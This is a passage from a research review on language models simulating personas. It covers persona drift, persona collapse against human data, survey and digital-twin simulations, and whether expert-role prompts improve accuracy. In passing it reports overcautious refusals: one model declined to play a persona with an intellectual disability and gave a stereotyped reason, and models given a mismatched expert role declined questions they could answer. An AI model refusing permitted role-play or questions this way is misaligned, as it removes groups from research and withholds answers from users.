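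In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that models departed from their default manner after coding too, in much longer sessions. They copied a real session at various points, interrupted the copy with a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and compared the reply with one given after meaningless filler of the same length. A model that typically said it had no preferences after the filler might choose Python after the real session. Of 23 models, 17 moved away from the usual assistant manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In a later round of tests, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted at all, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

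Unlike the loss of a fictional character, this shift didn't build up over time. Across 57 sessions, it was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Its size is uncertain, because five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average change. A reminder exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. Steering activations along one direction did not restore it, so the change in manner may not be movement along anything like the Assistant Axis. Both kinds of drift show that context can outweigh a model's starting character, but only the loss of an assigned persona is a return to the default.

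### Reminders

The simplest remedy for a fading persona is to repeat it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested when to do so and what to say. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 each played a student with moderate or high ADHD, who told a friend, played by DeepSeek, about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, counting both speakers. After every four turns, four judge models that could not see the persona prompt rated the latest exchange on 18 ADHD symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

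The researchers compared three kinds of message. The first repeated the full persona prompt, and the second was a two-sentence reminder to recall it. The third was an instruction about the behaviours that had changed, written by a separate model after comparing the latest symptom ratings with the first ones. On fixed schedules, the researchers sent a message after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. On adaptive schedules, they sent one whenever the total symptom rating had moved more than about four points from its first value. Each message was visible only for the student's next reply.

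| Message and timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares the rate of decline after the second rating, when the messages could begin to work, with the rate in conversations without messages. In those conversations, most of the visible symptoms disappeared within 28 turns. Every kind of message slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder. Adaptive timing had no significant advantage over a fixed schedule, although it typically meant sending four or five messages instead of three.

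Each reminder helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by 0.8 points on average over intervals in which the full persona was repeated, and fell by 5.2 points over the others. The second figure includes the early decline before any reminder, but the contrast still suggests that a reminder mainly affects the next reply. Sending five reminders instead of three made only a slight difference.

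The 87% figure needs more caution because the specific instructions were based on the same symptom ratings that measured their success. They may have taught the model to display the questionnaire's items without making the student more convincing. This condition also differed from the others in several ways at once, including the extra model and its access to the recent conversation. The target was the student's behaviour in the first four turns, which may not have portrayed ADHD well. Leins and colleagues did not rate any human conversations, so some of the decline may be normal once a speaker has described the day's main mishaps.

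### Training for consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to stay in character instead of relying on reminders. They were motivated partly by simulated patients with depression, who tended to become cheerful after a few turns of therapy. They link this alignment artifact to post-training.

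They trained Llama 3.1 8B for three roles: a patient talking to a therapist, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a partner in open conversation. A larger Llama model judged whether each line was consistent with the persona prompt. The score for a conversation of *T* lines was

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ),

where *P* is the persona prompt, *r*ₜ is line *t*, and *J* is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent and 0 if not. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and adjusts its weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. Here each line was one output, which the model wrote with the whole preceding conversation in view. Before this stage, the model had been trained on example conversations in the ordinary way.

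The table gives the consistency scores by length of conversation, before and after training.

| Lines | Patient before | Patient after | Student before | Student after | Partner before | Partner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

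Averaged over all conversation lengths, training removed 72% of the patient's inconsistent lines and at least 95% of those in the other two roles. The trained patient still became less consistent as the conversation grew longer, but the decline was much smaller than before training. Even in the untrained model, the student's score hardly changed with length, and the conversation partner's rose.

For the conversation partner, training on example conversations alone gave almost the same average consistency score as reinforcement learning (0.980 against 0.981). The same training barely helped the student and left the patient less consistent than the untrained model. Larger models without special training were also inconsistent as the patient. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.64 in that role and Qwen3 32B scored 0.46, while both scored above 0.94 in the other two.

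The same kind of automatic judge produced both the reward and the final scores, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the judge. The judge matched human judgements 75% to 90% of the time in a check on lines from all three roles, and human ratings of a small set of conversations after training also supported the improvement. Training barely changed general instruction following.

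A more basic problem is that the reward treats a persona as fixed. In one transcript, the patient is Henry, a construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he is less "put together" than he pretends to be. The judge marks the line as inconsistent because the persona prompt describes a man who doesn't say such things. In a real patient, the same admission could be a sign that the therapy was working. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes like this.

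## Comparisons with people: exaggerated, flattened and missing variety

Repeat tests and long conversations compare a persona with itself, so they cannot show whether a simulated population resembles a real one. Testing that requires data from real people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such data to compare whole populations and introduced the term "persona collapse".

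### Measuring the shape of a population

Xiao and colleagues built 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, country, political ideology, hobbies, medical history and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. They combined the attributes at random and removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, but kept unusual ones, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant. Eight models played every persona. In each role, they answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, responded to 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves in free text. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

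If each respondent's 44 answers are the coordinates of a point, a population is a cloud of points. Three measures describe the cloud.

Coverage is the share of the human cloud that the simulated people reach. Around each human point, the researchers drew a sphere just large enough to contain that person's *k* nearest human neighbours. They then counted the spheres with at least one simulated person inside:

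Coverage = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*d*(*h*ⱼ) ≤ *r*ₖ(*h*ⱼ)].

Here *N* is the number of human respondents, *h*ⱼ is one of them, *d*(*h*ⱼ) is the distance from that person to the nearest simulated one, and *r*ₖ(*h*ⱼ) is the radius of the sphere. The term **1**[…] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Uniformity describes how evenly the points, each representing a simulated person, spread over the region they occupy. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest point from random locations in that region, and from simulated people to their nearest neighbours. If the points form tight clumps, a random location is usually far from any point, while each point has a close neighbour. The Hopkins statistic compares the two sets of distances. It is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 for clumps and 0 for a regular grid.

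Complexity is the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ. It depends on how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. Coverage should be read together with complexity because a line can wind through most of the cloud of human data points. In one illustration, a line reached a coverage of 0.89 although its points varied in only one dimension.

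### Eight models and 2,058 people

The table gives the results for the personality questionnaire. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait level in the prompt and the persona's questionnaire score. The last column is the gap between "high" and "low" personas, in standard deviations. Neither measure applies to the human respondents, because they had no assigned trait levels.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
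|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
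| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human population on all three measures. Seven of the eight produced clustered populations with about half the human complexity or less. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its simulated people varied in far fewer ways than real people do. MiniMax-M2-Her, a role-play model, produced a varied and evenly spread population that would have looked successful on uniformity and complexity alone, but almost all of it lay outside the human range.

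CoSER-Llama-8B produced the least varied population. It chose the neutral answer, 3, for 83.7% of all items and never chose 2 or 4. Across the whole questionnaire, the effective number of options used, out of five, was 1.36 for its personas and 3.69 for people.

Xiao and colleagues recalculated the measures for samples of 50 to 1,100 personas and found that a larger population did not help. The human figures soon levelled off, while the models' coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below them. The clumping got worse, so adding personas mostly enlarges the existing clumps.

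Training a model for role-play did not increase coverage either. Further training on literary characters cut Llama-3.1-8B's coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 (CoSER-Llama-8B) and Qwen3-32B's from 0.64 to 0.56 (CoSER-Qwen-32B). HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning, had higher complexity but a coverage of only 0.38. Its comparison with CoSER-Qwen-32B is approximate, because the researchers trained that model themselves as a stand-in for HER-32B's intermediate stage. Switching off Qwen3-32B's step-by-step reasoning did not change its coverage.

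Some of the mismatch probably comes from the design. Three levels on each of five traits allow only 243 combinations, so a model that followed the trait instructions and ignored everything else would produce clumps. When Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 real respondents instead, a two-dimensional plot still showed separate clusters, though such plots tend to accentuate them. The personas also came from several countries and the human respondents from one, so simulated Nigerians and Brazilians may fall far from the American respondents simply because they aren't American. Xiao and colleagues argue that this difference makes their estimate conservative, because the whole world would be harder to cover than the United States, which is true if the reference group is worldwide. The low complexity is harder to attribute to the design, since a more varied set of personas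 should have raised it.

All eight models had been post-trained, most were small or medium-sized, and none was a general-purpose frontier model. The experiment therefore can't establish whether ordinary alignment training causes the collapse or whether the largest models show it too.

### How large the exaggeration is

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the experiment, every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had an average *d* above 6 between its "high" and "low" personas. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues note that ordinary group differences in the Big Five usually lie between 0.1 and 0.5, and that under one convention, a *d* of 2 counts as "huge".

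This comparison is unfair to the models because each persona's prompt stated its level of the trait, whereas ordinary groups of people are not defined by that trait. The human equivalent would be to sort people by extraversion and then compare the extraversion of the top and bottom groups, which guarantees a large gap.

A short calculation shows how large. Suppose that a trait follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that "low" and "high" mean the bottom and top thirds. The groups then average −1.09 and 1.09, with a standard deviation of 0.53 within each, so

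*d* = (1.09 + 1.09) / 0.53 ≈ 4.1.

Five models still clearly exceed this: Qwen3-30B-A3B (7.7), Llama-3.1-8B (7.8), CoSER-Qwen-32B (9.6), HER-32B (11.0) and Qwen3-32B (13.7). Qwen3-4B (4.2) and CoSER-Llama-8B (4.1) are about level with it, and MiniMax-M2-Her (1.1) is well below it. The benchmark also depends on how extreme a "high" level is. If "high" means the top tenth and "low" means the bottom tenth, the same calculation gives about 8.5, and only Qwen3-32B and the two models trained from it exceed that. Several models therefore do exaggerate, but their figures are two or three times the human figure, not twenty or more times.

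Values this high also imply that the members of a group hardly differ. The questionnaire's scale runs from 1 to 5, so two groups can be at most four points apart, and a *d* of 13.7 requires a standard deviation below 0.3 points within them. Like R-squared, *d* doesn't distinguish exaggerated differences between groups from missing variety within them.

Xiao and colleagues describe a trade-off between fidelity and diversity: the models that followed their trait instructions best also produced the most polarised populations. They suggest that pushing the two groups to opposite ends of the scale is the easiest way to keep "high" personas above "low" ones. But in the normal population above, the rank correlation between the third a person falls in and their trait score is 0.94, which matches Qwen3-32B's fidelity, with a *d* of 4.1 instead of Qwen3-32B's 13.7. The trade-off is therefore a pattern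 in these models, not a mathematical necessity. Lower fidelity did not ensure more diversity either, since MiniMax-M2-Her followed its instructions least and had the lowest coverage of all.

### Variety lost without stereotypes

In the moral dilemmas, by contrast, variety disappeared because the models ignored the personas rather than caricaturing them. Each persona read one person's account of a conflict and rated, from 1 to 5, whether that person or the others were in the wrong. Assigned political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers, so left-wing and right-wing personas did not form the two camps that political stereotyping would have produced. Qwen3-4B gave all 1,144 personas the same answer to 17 of the 131 dilemmas.

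The wording of the task may have encouraged this. It told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which partly contradicts the instruction to answer from the persona's point of view. There were also no human answers to the dilemmas, so nobody knows how much the answers should vary with politics. Real conservatives and liberals may differ very little on disputes between relatives or flatmates.

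The lack of human answers also makes the models' apparent variety hard to interpret. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on personality, had the highest complexity on the dilemmas and used the five options almost equally often, much as random answers would.

Each persona wrote three self-introductions, which allows a check on this. For MiniMax-M2-Her, only 17% of the variation in style came from differences between personas, so two introductions by the same persona differed almost as much as introductions by different ones. For Qwen3-4B the figure was 51%, the highest of the eight models. But it also relied heavily on a template, and 13.6% of its introductions opened with the same sentence apart from names and numbers.

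On average, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 57% mentioned its politics, 30% its age and 23% its social class. These figures come from keyword searches, which miss indirect signs such as a neighbourhood or a job. Even so, in a simulated town of such people, an observer would see a mix of genders and nationalities but learn little about social class.

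Some people were missing from the simulated population altogether because a model refused to play them. HER-32B sometimes declined to introduce a persona with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyped depictions of vulnerable groups. Through this alignment artifact, a rule meant to protect a group can remove it from a survey. HER-32B also refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The lack of education is a reasonable objection, but HER-32B also gave as a reason that the personality might not suit a stable accounting career, which is a stereotype about accountants. None of the variance measures would detect this stereotype, because a refusal leaves no answer to measure.

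### Survey respondents

Politics explained too little in the moral dilemmas to form camps, but it explained far too much in models' answers to survey questions. Chen and colleagues gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B) the demographic profiles of real respondents. They used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60% to 69% for the models.

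These are extreme cases. With single answers, the median excess over the human R-squared ranged across models from 0.03 to 0.08 for the American questions and from 0.03 to 0.14 for the international ones. More capable models did no better, and Sonnet's median excess was larger than Haiku's in both surveys.

Chen and colleagues also worked out how the distortion would affect a team trying to find the group that holds an opinion most strongly. With Sonnet's single answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups in the American survey was 2.3 times the real one, and the simulation picked the wrong group in 50% of cases. In the international survey, the gap was 2.5 times the real one, and the simulation picked the wrong group in 72% of cases. Some simulated divisions were almost absent in reality. For example, education groups differed by 74 percentage points in the simulation,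 but by less than 5 in reality, on whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people.

Part of this exaggeration may come from the single-answer prompt, which told the model to predict how a specific person would respond, based only on the profile. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for every member of the first group and "disagree" for every member of the second. These guesses turn a real gap of 10 points into one of 100, even without any stereotyped belief. The demographic lookup table also gives one answer per profile and would exaggerate in the same way, so its R-squared would be a better comparison here than the human figure alone. The exaggeration remained when the models gave a probability for every option, which counts against this explanation as long as the measure uses the full probabilities.

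The models did not predict individual answers accurately, as good guessing should have. In the American survey, the lookup table and the best model each matched 58.9% of individual answers, while a simple statistical model (logistic regression) matched 62.2%. On the international questions, many of which used ten-point scales, the lookup table matched 38.8% and the models' single answers matched between 17.0% and 24.9%. The models were better at predicting whole populations. When asked for probabilities, they came close to the real spread of American answers, so checking only the overall percentages would not have revealed the wrong predictions or the inflated gaps.

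A lookup table shows whether a simulation is worth using, but not whether the persona improves it. To test the persona's effect, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) included a no-persona baseline in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They used 31 World Values Survey questions and the records of more than 2,000 American respondents. Two models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered each question with and without a persona that combined up to eight attributes, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity.

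| | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches without a persona | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| Exact matches with a persona | 36.6% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would match 27.3%. The paper's abstract states that personas "in many cases" significantly degraded performance, but neither overall difference is significant, nor is the difference on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Results on most individual questions hardly changed either. Overall, giving these two models eight facts about a person made almost no difference to how well they predicted that person's opinions.

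The subgroup results suggest a benefit that is not visible in the averages. Without personas, both models matched highly educated respondents better than the least educated. With personas, Llama-2-13B's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the least educated and fell from 38.4% to 37.5% for the highly educated. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 36.1% for the least educated and stayed at 41.3% for the highly educated. Both models also improved for respondents who were unemployed or had low incomes. A persona may therefore move a model away from a default that resembles better-off people. But only 45 respondents were in the lowest education group, each model answered only once, and both models are small and fairly old. Taday Morocho and colleagues also warn that the largest shifts, in either direction, tended to be in the smallest groups.

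### Digital twins

Demographic personas may fail because they contain too little information. A digital twin simulates one real person using extensive information about them. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to about 500 earlier questions, covering personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and behaviour in classic experiments. The participants and their twins then completed 19 new studies measuring 164 outcomes, on topics from political donations to hiring by algorithm. There were 1,784 participants, according to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, Scimex's news summary of the study's publication in *Science Advances*.

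The main accuracy score was 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and its human's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748, and random answers scored 0.629. People scored 0.817 when compared with their own earlier answers, but on a different set of questions. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were slightly less accurate than the full twins, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the hundreds of other answers given to the full twins added little to this score.

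They did improve the correlation between twins and people, though only to about 0.20 on average. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with only demographic information might both answer 3, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but the full twins' answers are in the right order. On the real question, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

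The twins are therefore more useful for ranking people than for estimating a population's average answer. They can save effort in ranking, since a conventional machine-learning model (XGBoost) would need data from about 180 participants in the new study to match their correlation. They were of little use for estimating averages, where they were typically off by 0.35 standard deviations, about as much as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be.

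The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was closer to that of the same model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to that of the person it represented (0.252). People's own inconsistency accounts for part of the second distance, but the result still fits the idea that the model has a strong default that personal details only partly override. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found similar flattening in a survey about trust in health care, where the simulated answers clustered around the middle of the scale. It did not find exaggerated group differences, as neither the twins' answers nor the people's differed significantly by age, gender or education.

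Peng and colleagues also conclude that their twins stereotype, but their evidence is weaker. It is that full twins were closer to demographics-only twins (0.132) than to twins without any information (0.175). The full twins' prompts included the same 14 demographic facts, so they would probably have been closer even if the model had used every detail in proportion. Comparing R-squared between twins and people, as Chen and colleagues did, would test for stereotyping more directly.

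Other distortions had a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more trust in people, and more comfort with algorithmic hiring and targeted advertising, than their humans' answers did. The twins also correctly answered factual questions that their humans got wrong. They showed the expected preference for the default in a well-known experiment on default options, but not in a newly designed one, which suggests that the model was reproducing published findings. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the overall results.

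### Groups that elect a leader

The strongest evidence for personas comes from group decisions. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) had 748 people discuss a survival exercise in groups of four, rate how willing they were to lead, and elect a leader. Members saw each other's names and pronouns in 88 groups and appeared as animals such as "Bear" in the other 99. Language models then took the members' places, read the transcript of the human discussion and held their own election.

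In the groups with visible identities, Gemini 2.5 Flash elected the same leader as the people 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. That is also better than choosing one of the two men in each group at random, which would match about 32% of the time because people elected a man in 65% of these groups. GPT-4.1 mini also matched people's choices significantly more often than chance.

The match weakened in the groups with animal names, where both models beat chance only if the people had elected a man. When the researchers also removed the personas, leaving the models with only the transcript, the match disappeared. Qian and colleagues conclude that a simulation of this kind needs identity cues. But besides demographics, their personas included each person's experience of leadership and survival, willingness to take risks, and opinion on whether men or women lead better. These individual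 details may explain more of the gain than gender or ethnicity, which would fit the better correlations of the full digital twins.

In the groups with visible identities, Claude Haiku 3.5 seldom chose the same leaders as people did, but its choices appeared better. The elected leader scored 2% below the best member on the survival exercise in Claude's groups, compared with 14.5% in human groups. Qian and colleagues interpret this as a correction for human bias, and say that Claude "masks" the bias that Gemini and GPT "mirror".

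A simpler explanation is flattened variety. When each model's agents completed the exercise themselves, the scores of Claude's agents varied less than half as much as people's. In 93% of Claude's groups, at least one man and one other member shared the top score, compared with 36% of human groups. When most members are equally good, almost any leader is a good choice, so a small shortfall is weak evidence that the voters were unbiased.

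## Expert roles: the same task with and without the role

People who write "You are an experienced cardiologist" usually want a better answer, not a likeness of a cardiologist. A paired comparison tests whether they get one by scoring each answer alongside the no-persona baseline's answer to the same task. For questions with a right answer, the effect of the role in percentage points is

Δ = (100/*n*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ),

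where *n* is the number of questions, *R*ᵢ is 1 if the model gets question *i* right with the role and 0 if it doesn't, and *B*ᵢ is the same for the no-persona baseline. Questions with the same result both times cancel out. If a role corrects 40 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 46, Δ is only −0.6, although 86 results have changed.

Testing the same questions with and without the role controls for question difficulty, but it can't show which part of the prompt had the effect. A role prompt adds length and instructions as well as an identity. Better experiments therefore include other prompts, such as one that assigns expertise in the wrong field or one that gives general advice of similar length.

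### Questions with an answer key

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tried 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions and found that none did significantly better than no role. Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School repeated the test in December 2025 with six models and harder questions, nearly 200 from GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) and 300 from MMLU-Pro (a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects). According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, expert roles brought no consistent gain, and giving physics questions to a "physics expert" made little difference.

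Telling the model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models, and an expert role in the wrong field sometimes did too. Models given the wrong role occasionally declined to answer because the question was outside their supposed expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Models therefore do respond to roles, even though expert roles didn't raise accuracy. A role can't add knowledge that the model lacks, though it can stop the model from giving an answer it would otherwise get right.

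Results vary by model, though, and some are more favourable. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting worse on none when given the role of an expert in the question's specific area, such as ancient history. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on half as many when given the role of a very narrow expert, such as one in Minoan civilisation. Irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower performance by almost 30 points, but that figure comes from the worst persona in each group.

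### A whole profile instead of a sentence

A one-sentence role may not be enough to make a model work like a specialist. In *Scientific Agents*, Kassis (2026) tested a library of 503 profession profiles with a median length of about 2,500 words. Each covers a field's workflows, software, common errors and reporting standards. The bioinformatician's profile, for instance, includes a warning against treating two versions of the human reference genome as interchangeable.

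Gemini 3.8 Flash answered questions from nine science tests under five different system prompts, and its answers were scored using fixed rules. The table covers the 4,488 questions with a valid answer under all five prompts. The middle three figures are calculated from the published differences and may be off by a tenth of a point.

| System prompt | Content | Accuracy against baseline, in points |
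|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "You are a helpful assistant." | – |
| Role sentence | First sentence of the matching profile | −0.1 |
| Generic guide | Advice for any scientist, under the same ten headings | +0.3 |
| Mismatched profile | Full profile from an unrelated field | −0.3 |
| Matched profile | Full profile from the question's field | −0.6 |

The 95% interval for the matched profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2, and none of the nine tests showed a clear gain. The matched profile had no advantage over either the generic guide or the mismatched profile. The generic guide has about the same length and structure as a typical profile, so an advantage over it would have suggested that the specialist content helps. The mismatched profile has specialist content for the wrong job, so an advantage over it would have suggested that matching the profile to the question helps.

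The extra prompts also prevented a serious misreading. On the largest test, 27.9% of the baseline's first calls failed because of errors at the model's provider, compared with 1.2% of calls with the matched profile. If each failure counts as a wrong answer, the matched profile scores 71.6% and the baseline 54.0%. With only those two prompts, a reader could have attributed a gain of nearly 18 points to expertise. But the generic and mismatched prompts also scored about 72%, so the gain came from something that all the long prompts shared. Kassis could not determine why longer prompts failed less often. Once the software had retried the failed calls, the difference between the matched profile and the baseline shrank to 0.8 points.

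The profiles made each answer 2.2 to 4.5 times as expensive, which mattered more when the model worked as an agent. On 60 bioinformatics problems with data files and software tools, agents with the bioinformatician's profile solved an average of 46.7% over three runs, while baseline agents solved 56.7%. One of the runs showed no difference. Each attempt ended after 600,000 tokens or 35 minutes, and the software sent the whole profile again on every turn. Agents with the profile ran out of tokens or time in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 for the baseline agents. Among the attempts that finished in the first run, both groups solved about 88%. The profile seems to have lowered the score by using up tokens and time rather than by worsening the reasoning, although this comparison is imperfect because the prompt also affects which attempts finish.

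Kassis tested only one model, and an exam can't measure how well a model designs an experiment. Kassis works for K-Dense, which created the profiles. The company had an interest in a positive result, so the negative one is more believable.

### Where accuracy falls

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, reported larger losses. On MMLU, a four-option exam across academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest expert prompts and to 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that a role shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, and argue that the same shift helps with tone, format and safety. For example, a "safety monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

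The paper's full results support only part of the claim in its title. The table shows each score without a role and then with the expert role that matched the task. A judge model rated the written answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, % | Written answers | Refusal of harmful requests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
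| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Exam accuracy fell in all five models. The quality of written answers changed by less than a quarter of a point in four of them and dropped by 1.6 points in Mistral. Refusals increased in the three ordinary chat models but not in the two R1 models, whose training on reasoning examples had almost eliminated their tendency to refuse. The improvement in alignment is therefore mostly an increase in refusals, because the role amounts to an instruction to watch for harm.

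Llama's 22-point loss on the exam is also unlikely to be only a failure of recall. Its accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, but a model that couldn't recall the facts would still score about 25% by guessing. Something else probably contributed, such as answers in a form that the scoring rule didn't recognise.

These were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kassis's profiles were thousands of words long but lowered a much newer model's score by less than one point, so the damage Hu and colleagues measured may not carry over to current systems.

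The researchers also built PRISM, a method that uses a role only where it helps. The model writes questions for each role, answers them with and without the role, and compares the two answers twice, in both orders. If the answer with the role wins both times, it becomes a training example for a small add-on to the network. A gate trained on the same comparisons switches the add-on on or off for each new question. In Qwen, the gate turned it on for about 6% of exam questions and for 73% to 78% of safety prompts. Exam accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the rating of written answers rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

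### A role can shift the default answer

A role can also change accuracy by making one kind of answer more likely. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked five medical models whether to send patients home, to routine care or to emergency care. They used 1,466 emergency-department cases of suspected stroke or mini-stroke and 201 primary-care cases describing mostly milder complaints. Giving the models a one-sentence role as an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on the primary-care cases.

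Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that the role acts as a prior, a leaning the model brings to every case. If the role makes a model choose "emergency" for more borderline patients, the model's accuracy will rise in groups where most people need emergency care and fall where most don't, even if its medical knowledge is unchanged. A test with only emergency patients would therefore make it look as if the role had added expertise.

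The direction of such a leaning is hard to predict from the prompt's wording. When the researchers also described the physician as "bold" or "cautious", the cautious physician chose emergency care more often than the bold one in two models and less often in two others.

### Open-ended requests

Most requests to chatbots have no single correct answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had assigned a role and made two versions of each request, with and without the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

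A program checked the constraints. For the other measures, the researchers used a model to write yes-or-no questions from the version without the role, and Qwen3.5-397B applied the same questions to both answers. Expert depth measures how well an answer covers priorities, trade-offs and edge cases. Procedure measures whether a plan, program or document is complete and usable. Non-fabrication measures whether the answer avoids specifics, such as citations and statistics, that the conversation doesn't support. The table gives the change in points when the role was present.

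| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Non-fabrication | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.45 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.60 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | +0.05 | −27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.67 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.91 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −0.95 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.59 | −29.3 |
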